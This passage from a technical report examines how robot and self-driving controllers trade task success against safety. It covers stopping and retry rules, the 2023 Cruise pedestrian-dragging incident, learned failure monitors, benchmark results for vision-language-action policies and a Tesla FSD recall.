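$p_n$ is the chance that attempt $n$ succeeds given that the earlier ones failed, and $V$ is the value of success. $q_n$ is the chance of damage, $H$ is the loss that damage causes, and $c$ is the value of the time used. The alternative is a safe stop, which has a value of zero. The rule covers only the next attempt, which is enough if later attempts are no more promising than that one.

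Suppose a placed mug is worth 1, a chipped mug costs 10, the time costs 0.02 and each attempt has a 2% chance of chipping the mug. An attempt then needs a success chance above 22%. The new controller's second and third attempts pass, at 50% and 33%, while the fourth falls just short at 20%. That last estimate comes from only 20 attempts, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. If the mug has slipped in the gripper and the risk of a chip is now 4%, the attempt needs a 42% chance, and even the third is no longer worth making. (If the failure has revealed a hazard, the robot may need to stop whatever the sum gives.)

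A robot can sometimes ask a person to reset the scene. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a study of robots that practise without routine resets, estimates the chance of success straight after a failure, $\hat p_{\text{now}}$, and from a fresh start, $\hat p_{\text{fresh}}$. The robot asks for help only if

$$(\hat p_{\text{fresh}}-\hat p_{\text{now}})\times 50 > \lambda_h \times 8.8$$

Here 50 is the robot time per success and 8.8 is the time a person took for a requested reset, both in seconds, and $\lambda_h$ is the weight on the person's time. If a second of human time counts the same as a second of robot time, a reset is worth requesting only if it raises the chance of success by more than 17.6 percentage points.

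Many teams would find a fixed cap simpler, such as stopping after two retries, but it ignores why the robot failed. In *RoboARCade*, Fable's next try succeeded 37% of the time after a precision miss, while Sol's succeeded 2% of the time after a wrong approach. A cap of two would stop Fable when another small correction might well work, and would still allow Sol two retries with almost no chance of success. *Practice Is Not Free* tested a retry limit of two. The success rate was 66% and each success took 10.4 seconds of human time, compared with 79% and 2.3 seconds in a comparison condition with the same policies. This is weak evidence against caps, because the confidence intervals for success overlap and the limit stopped the robot only three times.

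A cap is still useful as a backstop because the estimates of $p_n$ and $q_n$ may be wrong. Du and colleagues allowed up to 20 withdrawals per rollout in simulation, but nearly all rollouts used fewer than four. The progress check ended most bad attempts, and the cap was meant for the rare rollout in which the check kept triggering.

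## Continuing after the robot should have stopped

A robot should sometimes give up on its task when something goes wrong. If a mug starts slipping out of the gripper on the way to a shelf, the arm should set it down on the table, even if it might still reach the shelf. Carrying on would be an unsafe continuation, but it raises the success rate whenever the mug arrives.

### Three times in the trace

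Engineers can measure unsafe continuation with three times from the trace: $t_h$, when the hazard became detectable, $t_d$, when the software detected it, and $t_s$, when the robot reached a safe state. The total delay has two parts:

$$t_s - t_h = (t_d - t_h) + (t_s - t_d)$$

In these constructed rollouts, the mug begins to slip visibly at 5.0 seconds, and each one goes wrong for a different reason.

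| Problem | Detectable (s) | Detected (s) | Safe state (s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection | 5.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | The arm carries the slipping mug for 1.8 seconds, then lowers it to the table |
| No response | 5.0 | 5.2 | none before the rollout ends at 9.0 | The software logs a warning and the arm carries on to the shelf |
| Unsafe response | 5.0 | 5.2 | none | The gripper opens at the warning and drops the mug |

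A better detector would help only in the rollout where detection was late. In the other two, the software noticed the slip within 0.2 seconds, so the engineers need to change how it responds.

The time $t_h$ is the hardest of the three to determine. The robot's own detector cannot define it, because the detection delay would then always be zero. Using a simulator's exact positions can set it too early, since the mug may move before any camera could show it. A fair method is to choose a test in advance, such as a tilt of 10 degrees in the side camera's image, and apply it to the recorded images from both versions.

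The safe state also depends on the situation. An arm that cuts power to its motors while holding a mug may sag or let go.

Stopping a car in a live traffic lane can be dangerous. In 2022, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis, issued a recall because a car had braked hard while turning left across oncoming traffic. The software had determined that braking was necessary to avoid a severe collision. After a problem, a self-driving car should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, which may not be the least risky option.

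### When to stop

The earlier rule for retries applies to any decision to continue. If success is worth 1, stopping is worth 0 and time costs nothing, continuing is worth $p - qC$, where $p$ is the chance of success, $q$ is the chance of harm and $C$ is the cost of that harm. The robot should therefore continue only if

$$p > qC$$

With a 30% chance of success ($p = 0.3$), a 2% chance of harm ($q = 0.02$) and a harm 20 times as bad as the success is good ($C = 20$), continuing is worth $0.3 - 0.02 \times 20 = -0.1$, so the robot should stop.

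A success-only score sets $C$ to 0, so it never rewards stopping. Continuing is better than stopping whenever $p$ is above zero, and equal to it when $p$ is zero. A time penalty can make it worthwhile to abandon a hopeless attempt, but it gives the robot no reason to stop a promising attempt that is also dangerous.

If stopping carries its own chance of harm, $q_s$, the rule becomes

$$p > (q - q_s)\,C$$

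Suppose that freezing with the slipping mug in mid-air has a 1% chance of breaking it. The threshold then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and continuing becomes better than freezing. But if the arm can lower the mug to the table with a 0.1% chance of breaking it, the threshold is 0.38 and the arm should lower the mug. A controller with only an emergency stop may therefore have good reason to continue in cases where one with a safer way to stop should give up.

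### Intervals that the log cuts short

Most rollouts end at success or at the timeout, and recording stops there. If a hazard is still present then, the log contains only part of the continuation. For example, if an arm carries a slipping mug for 1.6 seconds before the goal test passes, the recorded continuation is 1.6 seconds, even though the arm had not reached a safe state.

Suppose ten rollouts contain a hazard, and each is timed from the moment the hazard becomes detectable. In four, the robot reaches a safe state after 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 seconds. The other six end with the robot still moving, after 0.8, 1.2, 1.8, 1.9, 2.5 and 4.0 seconds. The engineers want to know how often the robot would still be moving at 2 seconds.

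If they discard the six incomplete rollouts, the answer is one in four, or 25%. If they treat the end of the log as a safe stop, it is three in ten, or 30%. Both figures are too flattering. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient's outcome is known, counts each rollout only for as long as it lasted. Ten rollouts were still running when the robot stopped in one of them at 0.5 seconds, eight at 1.0 and six at 1.5, so the estimate is

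$$\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{5}{6} \approx 66\%$$

The method assumes that when the log ends is unrelated to how long the robot would have continued. This is doubtful here, since a rollout may end in success because the robot did not stop. Without the assumption, the answer could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on what would have happened in the four rollouts that ended before 2 seconds. A better approach is to record for several more seconds after the goal test passes, which avoids the problem and takes very little extra compute in simulation.

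Time in violation, the total time during which the trace breaks a rule, can be shorter or longer than the time to a safe state. In the earlier spring model, the force stayed above 20 newtons for only 12 milliseconds. If that impact cracked the mug and the arm then carried it for another 3 seconds, the time in violation would still be 12 milliseconds, but the time to a safe state would be about 3 seconds. If an arm instead knocks over a bottle and halts half a second later, the time to a safe state is half a second, but the time in violation keeps growing until the log ends because the bottle remains out of place.

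### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A collision in San Francisco shows how a vehicle can detect an impact, stop, and then make things worse by moving again. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The fullest account is an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, which includes a partly redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The times below, which Koopman combines from the report's two parts, are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

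| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves again, with the pedestrian beneath it |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
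| 5.8 | The mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It had been stationary for only a twentieth of a second.

The software detected the collision but had the wrong position for the pedestrian, so it classified the collision as a side impact. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car would either pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision, including where the impact was and how severe it seemed. After a side impact, it would pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error put the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the car moved off to find somewhere to stop.

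A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. According to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, its earlier trouble recognising her as a pedestrian made no difference, because it treated a collision with any non-vehicle as a collision with a pedestrian. It responded wrongly because it was mistaken about her position.

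By the three-time definition, the collision was detectable and detected at about time 0, and the response was unsafe. If the hazard is defined as a person under the car, the software never detected it. The wheel-speed check brought the car to its final stop 3 seconds after triggering. Koopman notes that without this stop, the car could have dragged the woman up to 30 metres.

Koopman argues that the car had time to stop before the first impact, but Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane. The second movement is much easier to judge. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating. Remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, so a short wait would have given them a chance to look.

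The incident is also a real example of a record that ended too early. On the night of the collision, Cruise staff relied on a 14-second video that did not include the second movement. In a draft statement for reporters, which Cruise reproduces in its filing, they wrote that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, after examining other data.

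The Cruise case is an example of unsafe continuation, but not a proven behavioural regression. The recall covered the driverless software in 950 vehicles from October 2021 to October 2023, and neither the recall nor the investigation showed that an earlier version would have remained stationary. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary, which suggests it improved on the old version. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its inquiry on the basis of the recall, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had by then ceased operating.

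Ordinary test drives would probably not have revealed the fault. In the data that NHTSA reviewed, 1,113 reports involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision. Engineers who want to know how a new version behaves after a collision have to create those cases deliberately.

### Detecting failure in learned policies

A robot arm can use a separate monitor to predict when its policy is about to fail. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built one for policies that learn from demonstrations. It scores whether the object is in the camera's view, whether it resembles the training images and whether the gripper is in a good position to grasp it. A network combines these into a score $h$, which is positive when the task still looks achievable. A second network then estimates the lowest score that the robot will reach if it continues:

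$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,h(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the proposed action and $\gamma$ is a discount on later steps. When $Q$ is negative, the monitor adjusts the action up to ten times, stopping once $Q$ is no longer negative. The researchers trained the monitor on about 500 simulated rollouts per task, about 40% of which failed.

In tests on a candy-picking task, the monitor identified 98.3% of the trajectories that would fail. It wrongly flagged 1.58% of safe moments and missed 0.84% of unsafe ones. On average, it gave warning 8.2 steps, or 410 milliseconds, ahead. An arm moving at 0.3 metres per second, with the reaction time and braking from the earlier examples, needs 200 milliseconds to stop. But if the policy commits to eight movements at 20 per second and the monitor cannot interrupt them, 400 of the 410 milliseconds may pass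 before the arm responds.

A common alternative is to train several copies of a policy and treat disagreement between them as a sign of trouble. Ahmed and Begum tried this with five copies. Given one safe and one unsafe moment, this method would rank the unsafe one as riskier only 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action.

A real arm succeeded in all 50 rollouts of each of two tasks when the monitor corrected its actions, compared with 20% to 25% of rollouts without the monitor. The comparison figures are somewhat uncertain, since 25% of 50 rollouts is not a whole number. The tests covered only rigid objects on a table, within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their original positions. The simulator also wrongly predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

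A larger limitation for detecting behavioural regressions is that "unsafe" here means the task is likely to fail. The monitor does not measure force, so it could give a good score to an arm that is about to bang the mug against the shelf and then place it successfully.

### Low harm from ending early

A controller can also look safe because it gives up. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, warn that a low safety cost may mean only that an episode ended before the robot reached its goal. They are interested in "safe dead ends", actions that break no rule but leave the policy no way to finish safely. In its simplest form, their measure of an action $a$ is

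$$Z(a)=P(\text{safe completion}\mid\text{history},\,a)$$

A safe dead end has $Z(a)=0$. Calculating $Z$ exactly is impractical while a robot is running, so the proposed method, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute. It intervenes mainly when the policy proposes an action that has just failed or led to a collision. It then ranks the alternatives by the policy's preference, their predicted safety and signs of whether the task can still be finished. The comparison method, RCD, considers only preference and the predicted safety of the next action. The table shows two of the six simulated settings.

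| Task and method | Success | Safety cost | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, original policy | 48.8% | 15.05 | 134 |
| Fetch, RCD | 30.8% | 2.97 | 96 |
| Fetch, VICS-G | 51.2% | 10.78 | 133 |
| Pick up, safety-trained policy | 92.5% | 0.40 | 45 |
| Pick up, RCD | 85.0% | 0.26 | 41 |
| Pick up, VICS-G | 93.1% | 0.34 | 46 |

RCD had the lowest safety cost in all six settings, but also the lowest success and the shortest episodes. Someone who looked only at the safety cost would miss that the robot finished fewer tasks.

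Ending early could still be the right decision. On the Fetch task, RCD has about 0.20 fewer successes per episode than VICS-G and 7.8 fewer units of safety cost, so it is the better choice if one unit of cost is worse than losing 0.026 of a success. On the pick-up task, one unit would have to be worse than losing 0.92 of a success for RCD to be the better choice. Whether ending early is right depends on the value of $C$ in the stopping rule, which the benchmark cannot provide.

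Nguyen and colleagues' approach, feasible-future decoding, also cannot replace a stopping rule. Stopping before the task is complete always has $Z = 0$, so the exact version would rank any action with even a small chance of safe completion above stopping. It can help a robot find a safer way to finish, but another part of the system has to decide whether finishing is worth the risk.

### Needless stops

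A cautious controller may keep stopping when nothing is wrong, which can be dangerous as well as annoying. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles whose software could brake unexpectedly when another road user approached quickly from behind, increasing the risk of a rear-end collision. Cruise maintained that its vehicles rarely braked this way, and did so much less often than human drivers. Cruise had also faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this criticism could have encouraged a design that moved out of the way too readily after a collision.

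The objection is strongest when the hazards are mild. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rollouts develop a hazard, and a detector stops 49 of them but also stops 19 of the 950 safe ones. With the earlier values of $p$, $q$ and $C$, each correct stop avoids a loss of 0.1, for a total gain of 4.9. If safe rollouts would have succeeded 90% of the time, the 19 needless stops lose about 17, so the robot would do better without the detector. If the chance of harm in the hazardous cases were 20% instead of 2%, each correct stop would gain 3.7, for a total of 181, far more than the needless stops lose.

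The result also changes if the robot can pause, check again and continue, because a false alarm may then delay it by only a few seconds. With a penalty of 0.02 each, the 19 false alarms would lose about 0.4 in total, and the detector would be worthwhile even for the mild hazards, provided the second check still caught most of them.

In simulation, engineers can test whether a stop was needless by repeatedly restoring the state just before it and making the controller carry on. This test would help interpret the constructed mug comparison, where the old controller had 26 safe failures and the new one had 11. If carrying on from the old controller's stops usually put the mug on the shelf without harm, the new version has lost some unnecessary caution, but if it often chipped the mug, stopping was a useful habit that the new version has lost.

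Nguyen and colleagues used a similar technique to choose actions, running four simulated continuations for each candidate. Judging whether the robot should have stopped takes far more. If each continuation had a 2% chance of chipping a mug, all four would be harmless 92% of the time, and the engineers would need 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one chipped mug.

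## What benchmarks show about success and safety

Most of the evidence on whether more successful controllers behave less safely comes from simulation, where researchers can run thousands of rollouts and record every contact. In the largest study, Fan and colleagues tested 24 vision-language-action policies on LIBERO's tabletop tasks, RoboCasa365's kitchen tasks or both. They left the tasks, starting states and goal tests unchanged, so their success rates can be compared with published ones.

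The safety checks use eight kinds of rule. Four protect the surroundings by limiting the arm's force on furniture, a carried object's force on furniture, the highest force in any contact, and how far the robot pushes objects unrelated to the task. Two forbid tilting a carried object too far or letting it slip in the gripper. The other two limit joint torque and forbid the arm to touch itself. Three to seven of these rules apply to each task, and a rollout is safe if it breaks none of them.

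### Unsafe rollouts at high success rates

Each of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO made 800 rollouts. Fifteen had average success rates above 90%, yet they broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of rollouts. The safest, VLA-Adapter, succeeded in 97.6% of rollouts and broke a rule in 18.0%. GR00T N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-7B's, but it broke a rule more often (28.0% of rollouts, compared with 22.6%).

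Two of the 18 policies were trained with reinforcement learning. They were safe in 76.4% and 78.2% of rollouts, which is typical of this group, so these results don't suggest that reinforcement learning makes a policy unusually unsafe. One of them, π-RL-130, exceeded the force limit in 12% of rollouts on one group of tasks, more than any other policy. But with so many figures, at least one was bound to be unusual.

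The kitchen tasks in RoboCasa365 are harder. For each of the nine policies tested on them, between 38.0% and 55.8% of successes broke a rule. Five of these policies ran 900 rollouts each from the same starting states. The last column of the table follows from the others by subtraction.

| Policy | Success | Safe rollouts | Unsafe successes | Unsafe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 28.0% |
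| GR00T N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 30.4% | 18.4% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 31.1% | 20.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 12.2% |

The total share of unsafe rollouts barely changes, from 48.0% for the least successful policy to 49.9% for the most successful. The share of successes that break a rule also stays between 45.5% and 47.5%. Unsafe successes become more common because more rollouts succeed, so looking at them alone could make better policies seem more dangerous. A kitchen owner who switched from the least successful policy to the most successful would get nearly twice as many finished tasks and about the same number of unsafe rollouts. That would be a good change, although it is disappointing that the more skilled policy is no safer.

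These five policies come from different developers, so the table cannot show what happens when one team updates its own controller.

### Successive versions of the same model

A few of the policies are successive releases from one model family, so comparing them is closer to replacing an old controller with a new one. The table below compares Fan and colleagues' results within each family, which they do not do themselves. Brackets give an approximate 95% interval for each change in percentage points, based on 800 rollouts per policy on LIBERO and 900 on RoboCasa365.

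| Older and newer version | Success (%) | Safe rollouts (%) | Unsafe successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 to π0.5, LIBERO | 93.9 → 96.6 (+0.7 to +4.8) | 77.5 → 77.6 (−4.0 to +4.2) | 19.2 → 21.4 (−1.8 to +6.1) |
| π0 to π0.5, RoboCasa365 | 32.4 → 42.3 (+5.4 to +14.3) | 44.1 → 51.2 (+2.5 to +11.7) | 12.3 → 19.8 (+4.1 to +10.8) |
| OpenVLA-7B to OpenVLA-OFT-7B, LIBERO | 69.4 → 97.8 (+25.0 to +31.7) | 77.4 → 80.1 (−1.3 to +6.8) | 10.8 → 18.1 (+3.9 to +10.8) |
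| GR00T N1.5 to N1.6, RoboCasa365 | 47.2 → 53.6 (+1.7 to +10.9) | 40.7 → 51.0 (+5.8 to +14.9) | 26.3 → 24.6 (−5.8 to +2.2) |
| GR00T N1.6 to N1.7, LIBERO | 97.1 → 94.2 (−4.9 to −0.9) | 78.4 → 72.0 (−10.6 to −2.2) | 20.0 → 24.0 (−0.1 to +8.1) |

The intervals treat the two versions' rollouts as independent. In every pair except GR00T N1.5 and N1.6, both versions ran from the same starting states, so case-by-case results would allow a more precise comparison.

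On LIBERO, there is little evidence of a behavioural regression from π0 to π0.5. Success and unsafe successes both rose, but the increase in unsafe successes could easily be chance, and the number of safe rollouts went from 620 to 621 out of 800.

That average combines two changes in opposite directions. Safe rollouts fell from 84.5% to 75.5% on the ten spatial tasks and rose from 90.5% to 98.0% on the ten object tasks. The fall came from π0.5 pushing bystander objects more than 5 mm in 23.5% of the spatial rollouts, compared with 12.5% for π0. The researchers later reduced this pushing by training on pairs of successes. If a team had chosen the spatial tasks as its group $G$ in advance, with a tolerance below nine points, the fall would count as a behavioural regression. Here, though, the group was singled out only after all four had been examined, and the interval for the fall includes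 zero once corrected for that. The interval for the improvement on the object tasks still excludes zero after the same correction.

In the kitchens, π0.5 was clearly better than π0 overall. It succeeded more often, more of its rollouts were safe, and the average severity of its violations fell from 0.318 to 0.195 on the scale from 0 to 1. Unsafe successes rose from 111 to 178, but unsafe failures fell from about 392 to 261. The share of rollouts with contact forces above 200 newtons fell from 51.7% to 33.7%, while the share with excessive tilting of a carried object rose from 8.0% to 19.4%. A robot can only tilt an object after picking it up, so some of that increase may reflect π0.5 picking up objects more often.

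From the older OpenVLA model to the newer one, success on LIBERO's group of ten longer tasks rose from 41% to 96%, while the share of safe rollouts fell from 79.5% to 69.0%. About four in five of the older model's failures on those tasks broke no safety rule, so turning failures into successes could prevent few violations.

GR00T improved in both success and safety from N1.5 to N1.6, then got worse in both from N1.6 to N1.7 on the other benchmark. The second change is not a behavioural regression by the earlier definition, because success also fell. But a team might dismiss the drop in success from 97.1% to 94.2% without noticing that unsafe rollouts had risen by six percentage points.

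None of the five pairs clearly combines higher success with fewer safe rollouts overall. This is mildly reassuring, but each pair spans a large step between model generations, and the tests don't include delayed camera images or similar faults. A team that retrains its own controller for one task could get a different result.

### Evidence against a general trade-off

Fan and colleagues found a weak tendency for more successful policies to be safer, the opposite of what we would expect if policies usually sacrificed safety for success. They used Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of results. A pair agrees if the result with higher success is also the safer one. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1.

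Across 76 combinations of policy and task group, tau was 0.53. Most of this comes from task difficulty, because the kitchen tasks lower both success and safety. Within a single task group, tau was 0.34, which means that the policy with the higher success rate was also safer in about two pairs out of three. The relationship was statistically clear in only two of the five groups. The calculation left out the five kitchen policies in the first table because their safety hardly varied.

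Violations were also more common among failures (58%) than among successes (22%), which counts against a general trade-off between success and safety. Very little of the measured safety came from robots that did nothing, which counts against it too. For most combinations of policy and task group, every rollout included some contact, and excluding the rollouts without contact never changed a safety rate by more than 3.8 points.

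However, a correlation between success and safety across many policies does not rule out a trade-off within one of them. A larger network with better training data may be both more successful and gentler than other policies, but its developers could still make it rougher by rewarding speed.

### Short forces and lasting displacements

Fan and colleagues also measured how long violations last. In a typical rollout that exceeded the force limit, the longest stretch above it was one time step (50 milliseconds) on LIBERO and four (200 milliseconds) on RoboCasa365. A bystander object that the robot had pushed too far typically stayed out of place for more than two seconds. Carried objects stayed tilted for about 1.2 seconds on LIBERO and nearly three seconds on RoboCasa365.

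Force violations that last a single time step may be noise. Counting only those that lasted at least two steps removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% of those in the kitchens. With this stricter count, the fifteen LIBERO policies with success above 90% were still unsafe in 10% to 22% of rollouts, and 26% to 46% of kitchen successes still broke a rule. The stricter count may also discard real impacts, which can be shorter than one time step.

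The different durations affect how useful a warning would be. If a monitor detects a tilting cup, the robot has a second or more to level it. Forces usually crossed the limit with little sign of building up first, so the robot would have to slow down before contact.

### How much depends on the rules

Raising the force limit from 200 to 500 newtons increases the share of safe rollouts from 78.1% to 87.0% on LIBERO and from 49.1% to 76.8% in the kitchens, averaged over all the policies Fan and colleagues tested. Also relaxing the limits on displacement, tilt and torque, to 50 mm, 30 degrees and 176 newton metres, reduces unsafe successes to 2.1% of rollouts on LIBERO and 10.3% in the kitchens.

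Rankings are steadier, with an average tau of 0.84 between the original ranking of policies and the new one across six moderate changes to the limits. This is partly because some changes had no effect; no policy came near the torque limit, for example. Among the rankings in which at least one value changed, the average was 0.75. With a force limit of 500 newtons, the policy originally ranked safest was either replaced or tied for first in all five groups of tasks. Two versions of one controller will often be closer together than 18 unrelated policies, so a difference of a few points between them should hold at more than one limit before anyone relies on it.

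Counting violations is also uninformative for some tasks. When policies moved an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a rule in every success. When they moved an object from a counter into a cabinet, which resembles the mug task, even the safest policy broke a rule in 76.7% of its successes. If an old and a new version both break a rule every time, engineers also need to measure the size of the violations to compare them.

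### Hazards placed in the way

*SafeStage* contains 97 simulated tasks in which the most direct route is dangerous. Each task has at least one safe solution and at least one unsafe shortcut that still passes the goal test. The benchmark groups the tasks into three stages according to when the hazard should first change what the robot does.

In the initial-state tasks, the robot must deal with a hazard before it moves its target. For instance, it must put a coffee can on a plate, but a bottle leaning on the can will fall if the robot takes the can first. In the execution-time tasks, the hazard is along the way, such as a stack of cans between an apple and its bin. In the final-state tasks, the robot can leave a dangerous result behind. For example, an orange dropped from too high may pass the goal test and then roll off the plate. To catch this, the simulator runs for five more seconds after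 the goal test passes, with the robot held still.

Four policies attempted every task 30 times. The results below are averages over the four, using ordinary instructions.

| Stage | Tasks | Success | Safe success | Rollouts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 27 | 30.5% | 3.8% | 91.8% |
| Execution | 40 | 34.8% | 17.1% | 67.9% |
| Final state | 30 | 35.2% | 5.6% | 52.1% |
| All | 97 | 33.7% | 9.8% | 69.7% |

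Overall, 23.9% of rollouts completed the task unsafely, which is about 71% of all successes. This share is much higher than the 22% that Fan and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Every *SafeStage* task contains a deliberate trap, so the 71% shows how rarely these policies detect a trap, not how often a robot in an ordinary kitchen succeeds unsafely.

The more successful policies did not have a higher share of unsafe successes. Cosmos3 succeeded in 52.2% of rollouts, and about 71% of those successes were unsafe. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in only 10.6% of rollouts, and about 79% of those successes were unsafe. Cosmos3 still produced over four times as many unsafe successes because it succeeded more often. GR00T had the lowest violation rate in the final-state tasks, at 39.3%, perhaps because it rarely got as far as placing anything.

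Adding a general request to work safely to the robot's instructions made little difference, raising safe success from 9.8% to 10.1%. Describing the specific hazard lowered safe success to 5.9% and overall success to 22.0%, perhaps because these policies cope badly with longer instructions. A warning in the prompt would therefore be a poor remedy for a version that had become less safe.

People who watched 240 of the rollouts on video mostly agreed with the automatic safety checks. The checks caught 98.8% of the violations people marked, and people agreed with 95.8% of the violations the checks reported.

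### Partial success on household tasks

In longer household activities, robots rarely finish, so the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark gives credit for each completed subgoal. Rasouli and colleagues reran the two best policies from its 2025 challenge on 20 activities and added two conditions to the score:

$$sQ=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,p_i\,h_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of subgoals and $g_i$ is 1 if the robot achieved subgoal $i$. The original score uses only $g_i$. $p_i$ becomes 0 if an object that should be upright is tilted by more than 30 degrees, and $h_i$ becomes 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled a critical object.

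With the safety conditions included, the winning policy's average score fell from 0.256 to 0.239 and the runner-up's from 0.192 to 0.173. These drops were small, even though the two policies averaged more than one violation for every two rollouts, because many violations also caused the robot to fail the subgoal. For example, a robot that drops a plate and never recovers it scores zero for that plate with or without the safety conditions. The runner-up's score fell further, from 0.200 to 0.050, on rearranging a kitchen, where robots more often mishandled an appliance but still put it away.

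The researchers also tried a score that gives extra credit for each supporting object, such as a chopping board, that the robot leaves undisturbed. On the cabbage-cooking task, the winning policy completed no subgoals and still scored 0.389. A team that used this score to compare versions could reward a robot for not attempting the task.

They ran the winner's published network with the published random seeds and got scores that differed from the official ones by more than 27 percentage points on three activities. They suspect that small variations in the simulator's lighting and rendering caused the differences. If an unchanged controller's score can vary that much on a single activity, a similar gap between an old and a new version is weak evidence that one is better.

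*SafeManip* checks whether policies follow rules about the order and timing of events, and counts violations only against the occasions when a rule applied. Seven policies tested on RoboCasa365 and LIBERO showed the same general pattern as in the other studies: higher success did not reliably mean safer movement, and the rules that policies broke varied with the type and length of task. *SafeManip* records only whether a rule was broken, so it cannot show whether violations became more severe.

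### What experts see in successful rollouts

Human ratings provide a check that does not depend on a chosen force limit. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu and colleagues collected more than 13,000 recordings of real robots and compared experts' quality ratings with several automatic labels. Success or failure alone had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings. The correlation is low partly because a yes-or-no label cannot rank one success above another. With about 37% failures in the rated recordings, even a label that perfectly separated good attempts from bad ones would reach only about 0.84.

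A score that also used smoothness, visible collisions and time reached 0.78. With its weights adjusted to match experts' rankings, it reached 0.90, about the same as one expert's agreement with the others. An automatic score can therefore reproduce most of what experts see on video, but it also misses force, which they can't see there.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) had three experts grade 908 successful attempts by three models on four tasks. Many were poor, with collisions, unstable movements or repeated drops before the robot finished, and some seemed to succeed by luck. π0 did particularly badly, although its output probabilities indicated high confidence. A monitor that relied on that confidence would have missed much of the clumsy behaviour.

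### From simulated forces to a real arm

These studies consistently show that success rates, even high ones, miss a lot of unsafe or clumsy behaviour. They provide much weaker evidence of how much damage that behaviour would cause. The simulator behind Fan and colleagues' results smooths short impacts and measures force without modelling whether it breaks the object. A contact of 250 newtons might shatter a glass or leave a cupboard undamaged, but both count as the same violation.

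The rules alone would not be enough to repeat the measurements on a physical robot, because the arm's sensors cannot detect one household object striking another. Tracking every object not involved in the task also requires external cameras.

Fan and colleagues ran a small test on a real SO-101, a cheap five-jointed arm. They trained a policy called SmolVLA on 200 demonstrations and had it put four packaged items in a box, with ten attempts each. The arm had no usable force sensing, so one of the researchers watched the videos to check whether the robot moved another object and whether the target slipped or fell before the intended release.

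The real robot arm succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts, and 4 of those successes were unsafe. With so few attempts, the true share of successes that are unsafe could plausibly be from 6% to 34%. In all four, the item slipped or dropped early but still landed in the box. No policy broke the slipping rule in the 14,400 simulated LIBERO rollouts, although the simulator required a downward slip of 2 cm, while the researcher looked for any visible slide. Still, a team relying on the simulation would have had no reason to expect the fault seen in every unsafe success on the real arm.

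## Software updates to self-driving vehicles

Few robot owners publish what happens after they install an update. Self-driving vehicles are an exception, because a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in vehicles on US roads has to file a recall report with NHTSA, even if a software download fixes it. A report shows that a new version behaved worse than the old one only if the manufacturer traces the defect to a particular release. Recall reports do not include success rates, so they cannot show whether the new version was also better at ordinary driving.

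### Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3

FSD (Full Self-Driving) Beta was a driver-assistance system that Tesla tested with selected owners. Version 10.3 came out on 23 October 2021. According to Cristovao's *Tesla releases FSD Beta 10.3.1 to address issues in 10.3*, it offered many improvements and a choice of driving styles. It also made some cars warn of and brake for collisions that were not imminent.

Tesla explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). In two standby modes, one of the car's two computer chips slept to save power. When the car woke up, the chips could lose communication with each other, which made the neural networks that process video run irregularly. As a result, the software sometimes calculated a negative velocity for another vehicle and reacted as if a crash were imminent.

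Owners began reporting false alarms the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it restored an earlier version, switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, or did both. By that evening its engineers could reliably reproduce the fault, and on Monday they sent out a corrected version. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and all but 17 had the correction when Tesla filed its report on 29 October. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

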